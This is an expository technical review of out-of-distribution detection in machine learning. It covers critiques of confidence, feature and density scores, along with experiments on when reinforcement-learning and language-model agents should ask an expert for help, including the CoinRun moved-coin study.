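DART's first division of a stream into familiar and novel inputs relies on a classifier's confidence, as many detectors do throughout. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, the conference version of *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that no score computed from an ordinary classifier measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. Their argument has five steps:

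1. OOD detection is meant to establish whether an input comes from a distribution other than the training distribution.
2. A detector built on a classifier has only the classifier's features to work with, or the outputs computed from them.
3. Training adjusts both to separate the known classes from one another, and doesn't reward the network for keeping any other information about an image.
4. A novel image can therefore have ordinary features and a confident label, and a familiar image can have unusual features or a doubtful label.
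5. These scores therefore measure how unusual the features are or how doubtful the label is, and a better formula won't turn either into a measure of novelty.

Anyone who wants a detector to find wrong answers would reject the first step. For everyone else, the weak point is the fourth step, which covers only what can happen, so experiments are needed to measure how often it does.

### Features that training has no reason to keep

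Li and colleagues trained a small ResNet-18 network on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified 95% of images correctly. When they gave it pictures of dogs, the Mahalanobis distance separated them from images of the three training classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', because the network had learned the traits that distinguish a cat from an airplane or a truck, and dogs share most of those traits.

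Three classes make an easy target for this objection, so the researchers also tested four networks trained on all of ImageNet. For each one they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to separate familiar from novel images using labelled features of both. A real detector has no examples of the novel images, so the oracle serves as an estimate of the best that any detector could do with those features. They also gave the Mahalanobis distance some help. They found the main directions in which the familiar and novel features vary together, and kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions that gave the highest AUROC. If $A_M$, $A_S$ and $A_O$ are the AUROCs of the ordinary distance, the distance with selected directions and the oracle, the error of the ordinary distance splits into three parts:

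$$1 - A_M = \underbrace{(1 - A_O)}_{\text{indistinguishable}} + \underbrace{(A_S - A_M)}_{\text{irrelevant}} + \underbrace{(A_O - A_S)}_{\text{other}}.$$

The first part comes from novel images whose features resemble those of familiar images, and the second from features that carry no information about novelty but still add to the distance. Selecting directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average, and for the two vision transformers it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle. But the best 32 directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so an engineer who doesn't know what kind of novelty to expect can't choose the right directions in advance.

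Irrelevant features can hide a clear difference between novel and familiar inputs. Suppose a network's features vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and novel inputs differ from familiar ones by 3 units in a single feature. A distance that uses only that feature has an AUROC of about 97%. With 499 irrelevant features added, the squared distance of a familiar input averages 500 with a standard deviation of about 32. Novel inputs average only 9 more, and the AUROC drops to about 58%.

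Larger networks keep more of the useful information, but on ImageNet-OOD the oracle's error was still above 5% for the largest network the researchers tried, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale data. They call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because the oracle is linear and a curved boundary might separate some images that a linear one can't. The result also partly weakens the pessimistic reading of their argument, because an oracle AUROC close to 95% would mean that most of what distinguishes the new classes has survived training and the ordinary detectors fail to use it.

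If the third step of the argument is right, changing the labels will change what a detector can find, even with the same training images. Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, tested this on fetal ultrasound scans. They trained 160 classifiers on one collection, some to name the part of the body in the scan and others to identify the scanner, the image type or the mother's weight group. The classifiers trained to identify scanners were best at detecting scans from other hospitals with almost every score. The body-part classifiers were by far the best at detecting novel scans from the same collection that showed other views of the body.

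### Doubt about which label is right

Confidence scores lack any information that the features have lost. They also don't distinguish between a classifier being unsure which known label is right and none of the known labels applying. A photograph of a desk may get a probability of 0.5 for "keyboard" and 0.5 for "mouse" because it shows both. Many ImageNet photographs have more than one correct label. Li and colleagues used human annotations to identify such images, and found that classifiers were much less certain about them than about other familiar images. Separating them from ImageNet-OOD by uncertainty gave an AUROC of only about 60%.

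A classifier can also be as confident on unfamiliar classes as on familiar ones. A small network trained to distinguish cars from trucks labelled dogs "truck" with the same spread of confidence as real trucks. Confidence also did no better than chance at separating ImageNet photographs from the "striped" pictures in the Textures dataset.

The softmax formula helps to explain such confidence, because it compares the known classes only with each other. Adding the same amount $a$ to every output changes nothing:

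$$\frac{e^{z_c + a}}{\sum_k e^{z_k + a}} = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

A two-class network that outputs 10 and 5 for one image and 1 and −4 for another is 99.3% confident about both, although the second image may match neither class well. Max-Logit and the energy score also depend on the overall level of the outputs, but this helped only a little. Across 14 networks and three novel sets, the maximum softmax probability missed an average of 66.5% of novel images when it accepted 95% of familiar ones. Max-Logit, the energy score and entropy each missed more than 60% on average. With the largest DINOv2 model, Max-Logit still missed 44.8% of the images in ImageNet-OOD.

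These figures look worse than AUROCs of around 80% for the same kind of detector, partly because ambiguous photographs with several correct labels raise the FPR95 threshold.

Li and colleagues found similar failures with BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar examples, confidence scores also accepted at least 95% of examples from SNLI, a collection based on image captions, which is no better than chance. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so accepting an example is a mistake only if BART gets the answer wrong or the goal is to flag every change.

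Some researchers hope to avoid the problem by measuring epistemic uncertainty, the doubt about which model is right given limited data. This uncertainty shrinks with more training data, even though the world still contains as many unfamiliar things. Li and colleagues fitted a Bayesian classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks on top of a fixed network, and it got worse at detecting other classes as they added training data. Disagreement among the models in an ensemble, a common estimate of epistemic uncertainty, also disappears if they have all learned the same proxy.

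### Density without an alternative

A density model doesn't need a classifier, so the argument about labels doesn't apply to it. Its problem is that it describes only the familiar inputs. Let $p(x)$ be the density of familiar inputs, $q(x)$ the density of novel ones and $\pi$ the share of inputs that are novel. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, q(x)}{\pi\, q(x) + (1-\pi)\, p(x)}.$$

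For a fixed $\pi$, this probability rises with the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$. An input with a low $p(x)$ is probably novel only if $q(x)$ isn't lower still.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single measurement. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and novel ones a normal distribution with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio is then

$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = \frac{e^{-(x-2)^2/2}}{e^{-x^2/2}} = e^{2x-2}.$$

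If half of all inputs are novel, the probability that an input is novel is 0.03% at $x = -3$ and 73% at $x = 1.5$. A density score nevertheless ranks −3 as much stranger, because the density of familiar inputs is about 0.004 at −3 and 0.13 at 1.5.

Even with a perfect model of the familiar inputs, the density score has an AUROC of 85.5% here, while ranking by the ratio gives 92.1%. A deliberately wrong model does better than the perfect one. The detector improves as the model's mean moves to the left, and its AUROC approaches the best possible value as the mean goes to $-\infty$. A mean of −1 already gives 91.9%.

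But the wrong model does better only because it has a built-in assumption that novel inputs lie to the right. If they centre on −2, the model with a mean of −1 drops to 50%, while the accurate model still scores 85.5%. The example proves that a better density model isn't always better at detecting a particular kind of novelty, but it gives no reason to prefer a bad model when the kind of novelty is unknown.

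The same conflict appeared in real networks. The Mahalanobis distance amounts to a density model of the features. When the researchers gradually replaced its measured covariance with a plain one that ignores how the features vary, the model fitted familiar data worse but detected ImageNet-OOD better. They also tested a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, which did reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures, where it could often accurately reconstruct noisy pictures it had not trained on.

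Density also depends on how finely the model divides its data into categories. Suppose half of the training pictures show 1,000 equally common dog breeds and the other half show 10 equally common cat breeds. A model that records the frequency of each breed will treat every dog as 100 times rarer than every cat. Those frequencies are accurate, but they don't help someone detect animals that are neither dogs nor cats.

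### Changing the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that density scores also depend on the coordinates in which one describes the input. If an invertible function $f$ re-expresses a single measurement, the density changes by the formula

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}.$$

With several measurements, the determinant of the matrix of derivatives takes the place of $f'(x)$. Density falls where $f$ spreads points apart and rises where it pushes them together. Suppose that the brightness $x$ of an image lies between 0 and 1 and has density $2x$, so that dark images are rarer. One could record the square or the fourth power of the brightness instead, without losing any information:

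| Image | Density of $x$ | Density of $x^2$ | Density of $x^4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, $x = 0.2$ | 0.4 | 1 | 12.5 |
| Bright, $x = 0.8$ | 1.6 | 1 | 0.78 |

The dark image ranks as more unusual than the other image in the first column but less unusual in the last, even though every column uses the same two images.

Le Lan and Dinh's theorem is more general. It covers any density that is positive everywhere on a convex region and any continuous score $s(x)$ that stays above some positive number. A continuous, invertible change of coordinates can then make the density at every point equal to $s(x)$. The proof stretches one coordinate by the factor $p(x)/s(x)$, which divides the old density $p(x)$ by that factor and leaves $s(x)$. A second result shows that, in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of any two points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.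 Converting all data to a standard distribution, such as a bell curve, therefore doesn't determine how points rank by density either.

Le Lan and Dinh's construction uses coordinates chosen to make a detector fail, which nobody uses to store photographs, and they acknowledge that it doesn't carry over directly to discrete inputs. Their result rules out a general guarantee that density scores detect anomalies. A density score may still work well with particular pixels or features, but its success then depends partly on the choice of representation.

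The ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ avoids this problem because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor. But someone has to supply $q$, which means guessing what novel inputs will look like. Le Lan and Dinh note that one can also read the plain density score as a ratio with a uniform $q$.

Such guesses help when they resemble the new inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with an additional class for "anything else" that contained cups and skyscrapers. It classified bottles and cans as something else, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Outlier Exposure's additional training images improved their CIFAR-10 network's detection of most new classes, but not of handwritten digits, and reduced its accuracy on altered images of known classes by over 10%. For models like CLIP, the guess can consist of words. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* reports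 that a vocabulary of things outside the known classes improved on the best ordinary score for six of eight models, by 1.4 to 8.7 points, and that the choice of words seemed crucial.

### Novel images that contain the proxy

Detection becomes harder when a novel image contains the feature that the classifier has learned to use as a proxy. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this with Waterbirds, a set of pictures of waterbirds and landbirds against backgrounds of water or land. They varied the share $r$ of birds that appeared against the matching background. One group of novel images consisted of landscapes with water or land but no birds. The other contained house numbers and unrelated scenes. These are the percentages of novel images missed by a ResNet-18 trained at $r = 0.7$:

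| Score | Ordinary novel images | Landscapes sharing the background |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 47.53 | 74.68 |
| ODIN | 34.06 | 77.25 |
| Energy | 37.35 | 74.22 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.80 | 69.35 |
| Gram matrices | 0.65 | 58.25 |

The last score measures whether a network's features vary together as they did in training. Both feature-based scores detected almost all the ordinary novel images but missed most of the landscapes. In a test with only house numbers and unrelated scenes, they would have looked nearly perfect.

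The classifier usually gave landscapes the label that matched the background, calling 93.9% of the water scenes "waterbird" and 80.7% of the land scenes "landbird". A lake with no bird, like a CoinRun frame that shows the end wall without its coin, contains the proxy but not the intended object.

The correlation explains only part of the difficulty. The energy score missed 59.89% of the landscapes even at $r = 0.5$, where the background carries no information about the bird, and 74.39% at $r = 0.9$. Each figure is an average over four training runs with a standard deviation of over 12 points, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Misses among the ordinary novel images rose more clearly, from an average of about 19% at $r = 0.5$ to 51% at $r = 0.9$. Landscapes are hard to detect partly because every training picture contained water or land, whether or not the background helped to identify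 the bird.

The gap was similar for a classifier trained to recognise grey hair in a portrait dataset where most people with grey hair were men. The energy score missed 71.28% of pictures of bald men, compared with 13.94% of ordinary novel images. On a third dataset, of coloured digits, however, Gram matrices missed only 4.33% of the novel images that shared a colour with the training digits, so such images can sometimes be detected.

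A theorem in the same paper explains how a classifier can be confident without any evidence of the intended object. Suppose that the classifier combines the object's features with a proxy whose value is $v$, and gives the proxy a positive weight $2\beta$. If both classes are equally common and the image contains nothing relevant to either, the probability of the first class is

$$P(y = 1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2\beta v}}.$$

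With $\beta = 1$, a proxy value of 2.3 is enough for 99% confidence, and the confidence approaches 100% as the value grows. The theorem applies only to classifiers that use the proxy and doesn't establish how common such inputs are.

### Unfamiliar scans and wrong diagnoses

Feature scores were much better than confidence at finding the ordinary novel images in Waterbirds, but they aren't always better at finding a classifier's mistakes. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, compared the two tasks on photographs of skin and ultrasound scans of breasts. They trained networks on images without artefacts and tested them on 250 skin photographs with a ruler in view and 228 scans with written annotations. These are AUROCs for a ResNet-18:

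| Score | Skin: rulers | Skin: wrong diagnoses | Breast: annotations | Breast: wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 49.3 | 64.0 | 55.8 | 66.3 |
| Max-Logit | 48.6 | 63.7 | 57.9 | 69.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.9 | 62.1 | 77.1 | 52.7 |

Confidence was close to useless for finding artefacts, and the Mahalanobis distance was close to useless for finding wrong diagnoses on the breast scans. On the skin images, the two scores were almost equally good at finding wrong diagnoses.

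The researchers covered each artefact with pixels from elsewhere in the same image to see how it had affected the network. Some artefacts had made the network more confident, perhaps because they resembled patterns that went with a diagnosis in training. Some diagnoses were correct only while the artefact was present. Accepting these images improves the result of a test that counts correct answers, even though the network would fail on them if the accidental connection between ruler and disease changed. Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend applying both kinds of score in turn. This made diagnoses on the accepted images more accurate and let through fewer images with artefacts, but it also rejected more images.

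Wong and colleagues found the same division in their ultrasound study. Classifiers trained to identify scanners were best at detecting scans from other hospitals, but worse than body-part classifiers at deciding when to withhold a body-part prediction. The researchers suggest using the first kind of detector to decide when a model needs retraining, and the second to decide which scans to refer to a doctor.

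### When an approximate alarm is enough

Detectors beat chance on many benchmarks, often by a wide margin, which is the strongest evidence against the pessimistic reading. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), which tested 21 detectors on 56 networks, also disputes the idea that they only find misclassified images. Scores like the maximum softmax probability did much worse when the familiar images were ones the network had misclassified. Two scores that use richer features, NNGuide and Gram matrices, did almost as well on these as on correctly classified images, so they measured something besides the network's mistakes.

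Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally helps. In their comparison of 54 networks, those whose pretraining included ImageNet-21K were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD images, but ImageNet-21K contains the classes that the test treats as new.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) responds to Li and colleagues by arguing that some failures come from faulty tests. On a set of scanned documents, a detector had an AUROC of 32.6% because the "novel" class, memos, had been in the training data. Removing memos from training raised the figure to 91.1%. However, a check of 24 standard benchmark pairs produced only one warning, for a pair that Balachandran considers hard but clean, so this fault probably doesn't explain the results on ImageNet. In 19 tests without the fault, a classifier given labelled examples of the novel inputs reached AUROCs between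 87% and 100%, and no detector without such examples matched it. Li and colleagues found the same gap with their oracle.

An alarm can be useful without measuring novelty itself, as long as what it measures often accompanies novelty. At the average miss rate of 66.5%, the maximum softmax probability flags 33.5% of novel images and 5% of familiar ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that an image is novel by 6.7. If one image in ten is novel, 43% of flags are correct, which may well justify a second look. But fewer than 1% of flags are correct if only one image in a thousand is novel.

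In the same calculation for Waterbirds, a flag from the Mahalanobis distance multiplies the odds that an image is novel by about 20 if the novel images are house numbers or unrelated scenes, but by about 6 if they are empty landscapes.

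## Testing detectors on the moved coin

Trinh and colleagues ran an experiment in which one agent can ask another for help. They tested whether detectors react to an end wall with no coin, which is CoinRun's counterpart of the empty landscapes. In a more useful test, they checked whether detectors react to a coin in the middle of a level.

The researchers trained two agents with PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that Langosco's team had used. The "weak" agent trained only on levels with the coin at the end, and the "expert" trained on levels with the coin in random places. The weak agent then played 1,000 levels with moved coins, and each request for help gave the expert control for one step.

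The researchers didn't reduce an agent's reward for asking for help, because how much a supervisor's time matters relative to a mistake varies so much between applications. An agent that asked at every step would have earned as much reward as the expert, so they ran each method with many thresholds and compared average rewards at the same rate of asking.

### Doubt about the next action

Five of the methods measured how unsure the weak agent was about its next action. The agent draws each action from its probabilities, so the action it takes isn't always the most probable one. The scores were the highest probability, the probability of the action drawn, the raw network outputs for those two actions, and the entropy of the whole distribution. All five raised the reward above what the weak agent earned alone, even at low rates of asking, and they did not differ significantly from one another.

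The requests mostly came too late. The researchers found that the agent asked most often at the far right wall and rarely when it came to the coin. One interpretation they offer is that the agent registers the missing coin and the missing reward. More simply, touching the coin ended every successful training run, so the agent had little or no practice choosing actions at the wall, which could also explain why it asked there.

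Asking an expert for help at the wall can still work, because the level continues until time runs out. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, shows a similar agent jumping up and down at the end of a level with the coin behind it. An expert might lead such an agent back to the coin. Outside a game, a mistake may be harder to reverse.

A threshold at the 20th percentile of the training values flags 20% of training steps by construction. Trinh and colleagues found that it also produced requests on very nearly 20% of steps in the levels with moved coins, and that the rates also matched at other percentiles. Averaged over all steps, then, the agent was about as unsure on the new levels as on the old ones, so the number of requests alone would not have shown that anything had changed. The comparison isn't perfect, because the expert's actions altered the runs in which the requests occurred.

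### Deep SVDD on frames and features

Since the agent's doubts came too late, the researchers turned to its observations. They used Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that Ruff and colleagues published in 2018. It trains a network $\phi$ to place familiar inputs inside the smallest possible sphere around a point $c$, and the score is the distance from the centre, usually squared:

$$s(x) = \lVert \phi(x) - c \rVert^2.$$

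The threshold is a radius around the centre. If 95% of familiar frames fall within a distance of 1, a threshold of 1 flags a frame at 1.5. The method needs no examples of novelty, and it runs fast enough to score every step of a game. But the network is not trained to recognise which differences should move a new frame away from the centre, so a displaced coin will move the frame outwards only if the network happens to respond to the displacement.

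Trinh and colleagues collected frames from the weak agent's runs on ordinary levels and trained two versions of the detector, one on the raw images and the other on features from the penultimate layer of the agent's network. They expected frames with a coin in the middle of a level to score as stranger than any training frame.

When requests were equally frequent, both versions led to higher rewards than the action-based scores. The version with raw images was barely better. The researchers think this may be because the coin takes up far fewer pixels than the background, the ground and the monsters. The version with the agent's features was clearly better, but its requests came throughout the level, and the researchers found no correlation between them and the appearance of the coin.

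### Asking at random

The researchers also tried a method that ignores the game and asks with a fixed probability at every step. It earned significantly more than the action-based scores and about as much as Deep SVDD.

They suspect that random asking does well because some of its requests come early, before the agent has made a mistake. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose that a level takes 100 steps, that the agent has the coin in view for 10 steps before passing it, and that it asks on 10% of steps. An agent that asks at random will make at least one request during those 10 steps with probability

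$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%.$$

An agent that saves its 10 requests for the wall will make none. Both ask equally often, and neither has noticed the coin.

Random requests are equally common on strange and ordinary frames, so as a detector this method has an AUROC of 50% for every kind of change. This makes it the right baseline for the other methods. The reward earned with Deep SVDD was about the same as with random requests, so it is no evidence that Deep SVDD detected anything relevant. The action-based scores led to less reward than random requests, which means that they triggered requests at worse moments than chance would have.

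The algorithm in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), a theoretical paper, also queries a mentor at random. It first proposes an action, then searches its record for states in which the mentor chose that action. If none is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the present state, it queries the mentor. If one is, it still queries the mentor with a small fixed probability, and uses the answer to give less weight to candidate policies that would have acted differently. A frame with a moved coin could easily be close to a recorded frame in which the mentor went right, so the distance test would not trigger a query. A random query could still reveal that going right was now a mistake.

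### Two policies trained on the test levels

Because random asking had succeeded, Trinh and colleagues tested whether better timing was possible. They trained two reference policies directly on levels with moved coins. At each step, these policies chose whether the weak agent or the expert should act, and they learned from the resulting rewards. One received the raw frame and the other received the weak agent's features. Trinh and colleagues call these policies skylines and stress that they aren't practical methods, since an engineer doesn't normally have the new environment in advance.

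Both policies earned far more than every other method, and more than the expert playing alone. These are the shares of steps on which they called the expert:

| Input to the policy | Coin present | Coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw frames | 11.4% | 0% |
| The weak agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The policy with raw frames called the expert only when a coin was present. The frames therefore contain enough information to time a request well, at least for a system already trained on moved coins. Deep SVDD had access to the same frames but had not been trained on moved coins.

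The policy with the agent's features did not seem to use the coin's position. It tended to call the expert near ledges, where the agent has to either walk on or jump, and to choose how far to jump. Many of the coins in its training levels lay on ledges, and the weak agent often jumped over them, so calling the expert for the jump was a good way to collect coins without detecting them.

Both policies beat an expert who was in control all the time, although neither can have called the expert on more than 13.4% of steps overall. Some of their advantage must have come from choosing the better player for each situation, because a policy that noticed every moved coin and handed over completely would only have matched the expert.

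### Whether the agent represents the coin

Trinh and colleagues conclude from the second policy's behaviour that the weak agent's features don't capture the coin's existence. This would explain why scores based on the agent's internal state failed, and it would be an example of Li and colleagues' point that training gives a network no reason to keep information it doesn't need. Trinh and colleagues add that any method of asking built on such an agent without further supervision will be fundamentally limited.

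The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion. It shows that a policy trained on the features didn't learn to use the coin, which could happen even if the features encoded the coin. The weak agent learned to ignore the coin even though it was plainly visible in its frames, because something else predicted the reward. The second policy may likewise have ignored the coin because ledges predicted the reward well enough.

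In the table, the request rate was also less than half as high with a coin present as without one. This is hard to explain if coins often lie on ledges and the policy makes requests near ledges, because we would then expect more requests with a coin present. The features may contain some information about the coin, or about scenery that often appears with it. Averages over different frames can't distinguish these possibilities.

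Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, found coin-related features in another CoinRun agent, which they had trained with PPO for about two billion steps on levels with the coin at the end. They collected a few thousand frames, looked for patterns in the activity of the network's third convolutional layer, and labelled each pattern by the image patches that triggered it most strongly. One pattern responded to coins, and others to buzzsaws, platform edges and long walls.

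They also measured how much each part of the layer contributed to the critic's estimate of success. Let $a$ be the layer's activations and $F(a)$ the estimate that the rest of the network computes from them. The contribution of activation $a_i$ is

$$a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(t a)\, dt,$$

and the contributions add up to $F(a) - F(0)$. Coins usually contributed positively. In one frame, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background happened to lie next to a wall, and the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step. The researchers traced this to the network's mistaking the shape for a coin.

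These results show that an agent trained with the coin at the end can represent the coin, but not what the agent will do when the coin moves. Hilton and colleagues point out that every level ends with a coin and a long wall. If seeing the end of a level should raise the estimate by 2 percentage points, the network can add 1 point for each object, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The two versions are equivalent in training, but a coin without a wall would add 1 point in the first and 3 in the second. Hilton and colleagues' network does run past moved coins, so a network can have a coin-detecting feature and still ignore the coin.

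The evidence from Langosco and colleagues is also mixed. The coin made no discernible difference to their critic's average estimate, but when they mapped which pixels the estimate was most sensitive to, the map highlighted both the coin and the end wall, the wall at least as strongly.

A network may detect the coin in an early layer and lose the information later, which would reconcile these findings. Hilton and colleagues found their coin feature in the third of five convolutional layers, with four further layers before the output. Trinh and colleagues took their features from the penultimate layer. If this explanation is right, a detector that uses features from an earlier layer might do better. But the two teams studied different networks, and Hilton and colleagues used an older version of the game.

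Experiments that edit a network give stronger evidence about what it uses. When Hilton and colleagues edited their network's weights to remove its buzzsaw feature, it lost 12.76% of levels to buzzsaws, up from 0.37%. When they instead made the buzzsaws invisible to the original network, it lost 32.20%, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting them. The same could be true of coins, so failing to find the coin in one part of the network doesn't prove that there is no information about it elsewhere. The researchers didn't repeat the experiment with the coin feature.

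Work on the related maze game has similar findings. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes earlier research that found "cheese channels" in a maze agent, which are parts of the network that researchers could selectively switch off to redirect the agent. Trim and Grayston (2024) found features for walls and paths in a maze agent, and the agent tended to head for the top right corner even when there was no explicit goal.

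None of these studies examined Trinh and colleagues' own agent. A fairly simple direct test would be to draw the same frames with and without the coin, pass both versions through the agent's network, and train a small classifier to tell the resulting features apart. The ledges would be identical in each pair, so the classifier could succeed only if the coin had changed the features. Until then, the evidence supports the narrower claim that none of the tested methods flagged the coin when using the agent's final features.

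### Rewards and timely alarms

The experiment combines two separate questions: whether requests for help raise the reward, and whether they come in response to the moved coin. Trinh and colleagues' results clearly show that they raise the reward. But the expert was trained on the test levels and could help almost anywhere, with a jump or an enemy as well as with the coin, so a method can earn more without detecting the change that caused the problem. The two reference policies show this, since one asked about coins and the other about ledges, and both did very well.

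Conversely, a well-timed alarm can add nothing to the reward. Suppose a detector fires as soon as a coin appears in the middle of a level. The coin is still ahead, so the expert will usually go right, as the weak agent would have done. The weak agent then regains control and may jump over the coin a few steps later. The alarm was correct and early, but the expert's single action came too soon to make a difference. Trinh and colleagues suggest that future agents could ask for help over longer periods, which would also avoid constant switching.

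In many levels a detector cannot improve the result, because the moved coin already lies on the agent's route. The standard agent in *CoinRun* reached the moved coin without help in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. If Trinh and colleagues' agent was similar, a perfect detector could have improved the result in fewer than half of the levels.

A test of detection would therefore need its own measure, such as how often the agent makes its first request after the coin appears and before passing it. That figure should be compared with the one for random asking, which reached 65% in the invented example above. Trinh and colleagues' evidence on timing comes mostly from looking through runs, and none of the practical methods they examined closely reacted reliably to the coin.

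### Later tests of when to ask

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025; journal version titled *YRC-Bench*) shares several authors with the earlier study and extends it, comparing 23 methods in 19 environments: three grid puzzles, 11 video games from the collection that includes CoinRun, and five simulated robot tasks. Its CoinRun test levels differ from the training levels in difficulty, not in the position of the coin, so it doesn't repeat the earlier experiment.

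Danesh and colleagues put a price on help. If the expert earns an average reward of $\bar G$ in runs with an average length of $\bar L$ steps, each step under the expert's control costs

$$\alpha\, \frac{\bar G}{\bar L}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, leaving everything to the expert brings an average reward of about zero. Suppose the expert earns 8 points in 40 steps and $\alpha = 0.5$. Each request subtracts 0.1 points, so a method that asks 10 times benefits only if the expert's help earns it more than 1 point. The researchers averaged each method's results over several values of $\alpha$, since users will value the expert's time differently.

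They also had to choose thresholds without seeing the new environment or the expert. To do this, they simulated the setup on the training tasks, with a deliberately undertrained agent standing in for the novice and the fully trained agent for the expert. This worked well in most environments, but CoinRun was one of two notable exceptions, where a threshold chosen with knowledge of the test conditions did considerably better. The method also requires an estimate of how badly the real novice will do, and they left out environments where they couldn't imitate that level of performance.

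No method was best in more than three of the 19 environments. Random asking again beat more sophisticated methods in several of them, even though its rate had to be chosen in the same rehearsal. Scores based on the agent's outputs significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments, the opposite of the result with moved coins. This may be because harder levels make an agent unsure of its next move, whereas the agent in the moved-coin levels runs confidently past the coin. The ranking of detectors under one kind of shift may therefore be a poor guide to their ranking under another.

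Danesh and colleagues also trained reference policies on the test conditions, as Trinh and colleagues had done. These policies brought large improvements in 10 of the 19 environments. In 15 environments, policies that received the raw observation did better than those that received only the novice's features or action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues infer that an agent trained only to act by itself doesn't develop uncertainty information that is easy to extract. This evidence is broader than that from the coin game, but it has the same weakness because it depends on what a trained policy learned to use.

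In *When to ASK*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) replaced the expert with a small language model. Their agent plays FrozenLake, a game about crossing a frozen grid without falling through holes. It runs its network several times with different units switched off at random, and consults the language model if the answers vary too much. Consulting the model didn't help on tasks the agent had trained for, but the two together earned a reward of 0.95 on transfer tasks. As in CoinRun, a higher reward doesn't by itself show that the agent asked for help at the right moments.

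*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that requests help when it expects to benefit, rather than when it detects something new. The robot learns to predict the benefit from records of how much past interventions helped and how well it progressed alone. In simulation and in tests with people, this reduced unnecessary alerts and gave novice supervisors better support without making experts less effective. The method depends on records of useful interventions, which nobody would have for a change that has never happened before.

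Language-model agents also have trouble deciding when to ask. In *HiL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents tasks with missing or ambiguous information. Leading models scored 75–89% with all the information, but only 4–24% when they had to notice the gap and ask about it. These gaps are in the instructions, so the tests don't involve the kind of shift from the training data that the moved coin does.

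Elfeki and colleagues trained models by rewarding them for asking needed questions and avoiding needless ones, using 120 tasks each in database queries and software engineering. On 30 held-out tasks per area, the trained models asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training in one area also improved the questions in the other, which the researchers take as evidence of a general skill. But each reward depended on knowing which questions the task called for, much as the successful policies in CoinRun depended on practice with moved coins.

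## Novelty defined by its cost to the task

None of the practical detectors that Trinh and colleagues tried on the moved coin had information about the coin's value in the task, but a definition of novelty can include it. In *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021) separately measure how much a situation differs from earlier ones and how much the system loses in it. These two measures formalize the earlier table of changes that look new and changes that matter.

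### World, observation and agent

The framework separates the state of the world, $w$, from the agent's observation of it, $x$. A perceptual operator $\mathcal{P}$, such as a camera and its software, produces the observation $x = \mathcal{P}(w)$, and the agent chooses an action based on $x$ and its internal state. The experience $E$ contains every world state the agent has been through, including those it doesn't remember.

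A state $w$ is a world novelty if it differs enough from everything in that record:

$$\min_{w' \in E} D_w(w', w) > \delta_w.$$

Here $D_w$ measures dissimilarity and $\delta_w$ is a threshold. Observation novelty has the same form, but its measure $D_o$ compares states only as they appear through $\mathcal{P}$. Agent novelty occurs when the agent cannot match the observation to any state it knows, or enters a state reserved for unfamiliar inputs. An alarm from an OOD detector inside the agent would count as agent novelty.

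Both measures depend on the task, so two physically different states can have a dissimilarity of zero. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (2025), which generalizes the framework, also lets the designer choose a measure that ignores changes irrelevant to the task. Boult and colleagues advise caution because a new state may affect the task in ways that nobody predicted. For example, if CoinRun's designers had left the coin's position out of $D_w$ because it never varied, a moved coin would not have counted as a novelty.

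With $\ell$ for the loss, $a$ for the agent's action and $a^*$ for the best one, regret is

$$R(w, a) = \ell(w, a) - \ell(w, a^*).$$

World regret takes $a^*$ to be the best action given the true state of the world, while observation regret takes it to be the best action given only the observations. World regret therefore requires an oracle, an evaluator who knows the true state, and Boult and colleagues say that one can assign regret to an unknown thing only after the fact.

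Combinations of these measures define several named types of novelty. Most of the examples below come from *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty* (Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues, 2021), which applies the framework to a system that transcribes handwritten pages and identifies their writers.

| Type | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | Novel in the world, the observation and the agent | A new character that the system reports as unknown |
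| Imperceptible | Novel in the world but not in the observation | Paper with an unfamiliar microscopic composition |
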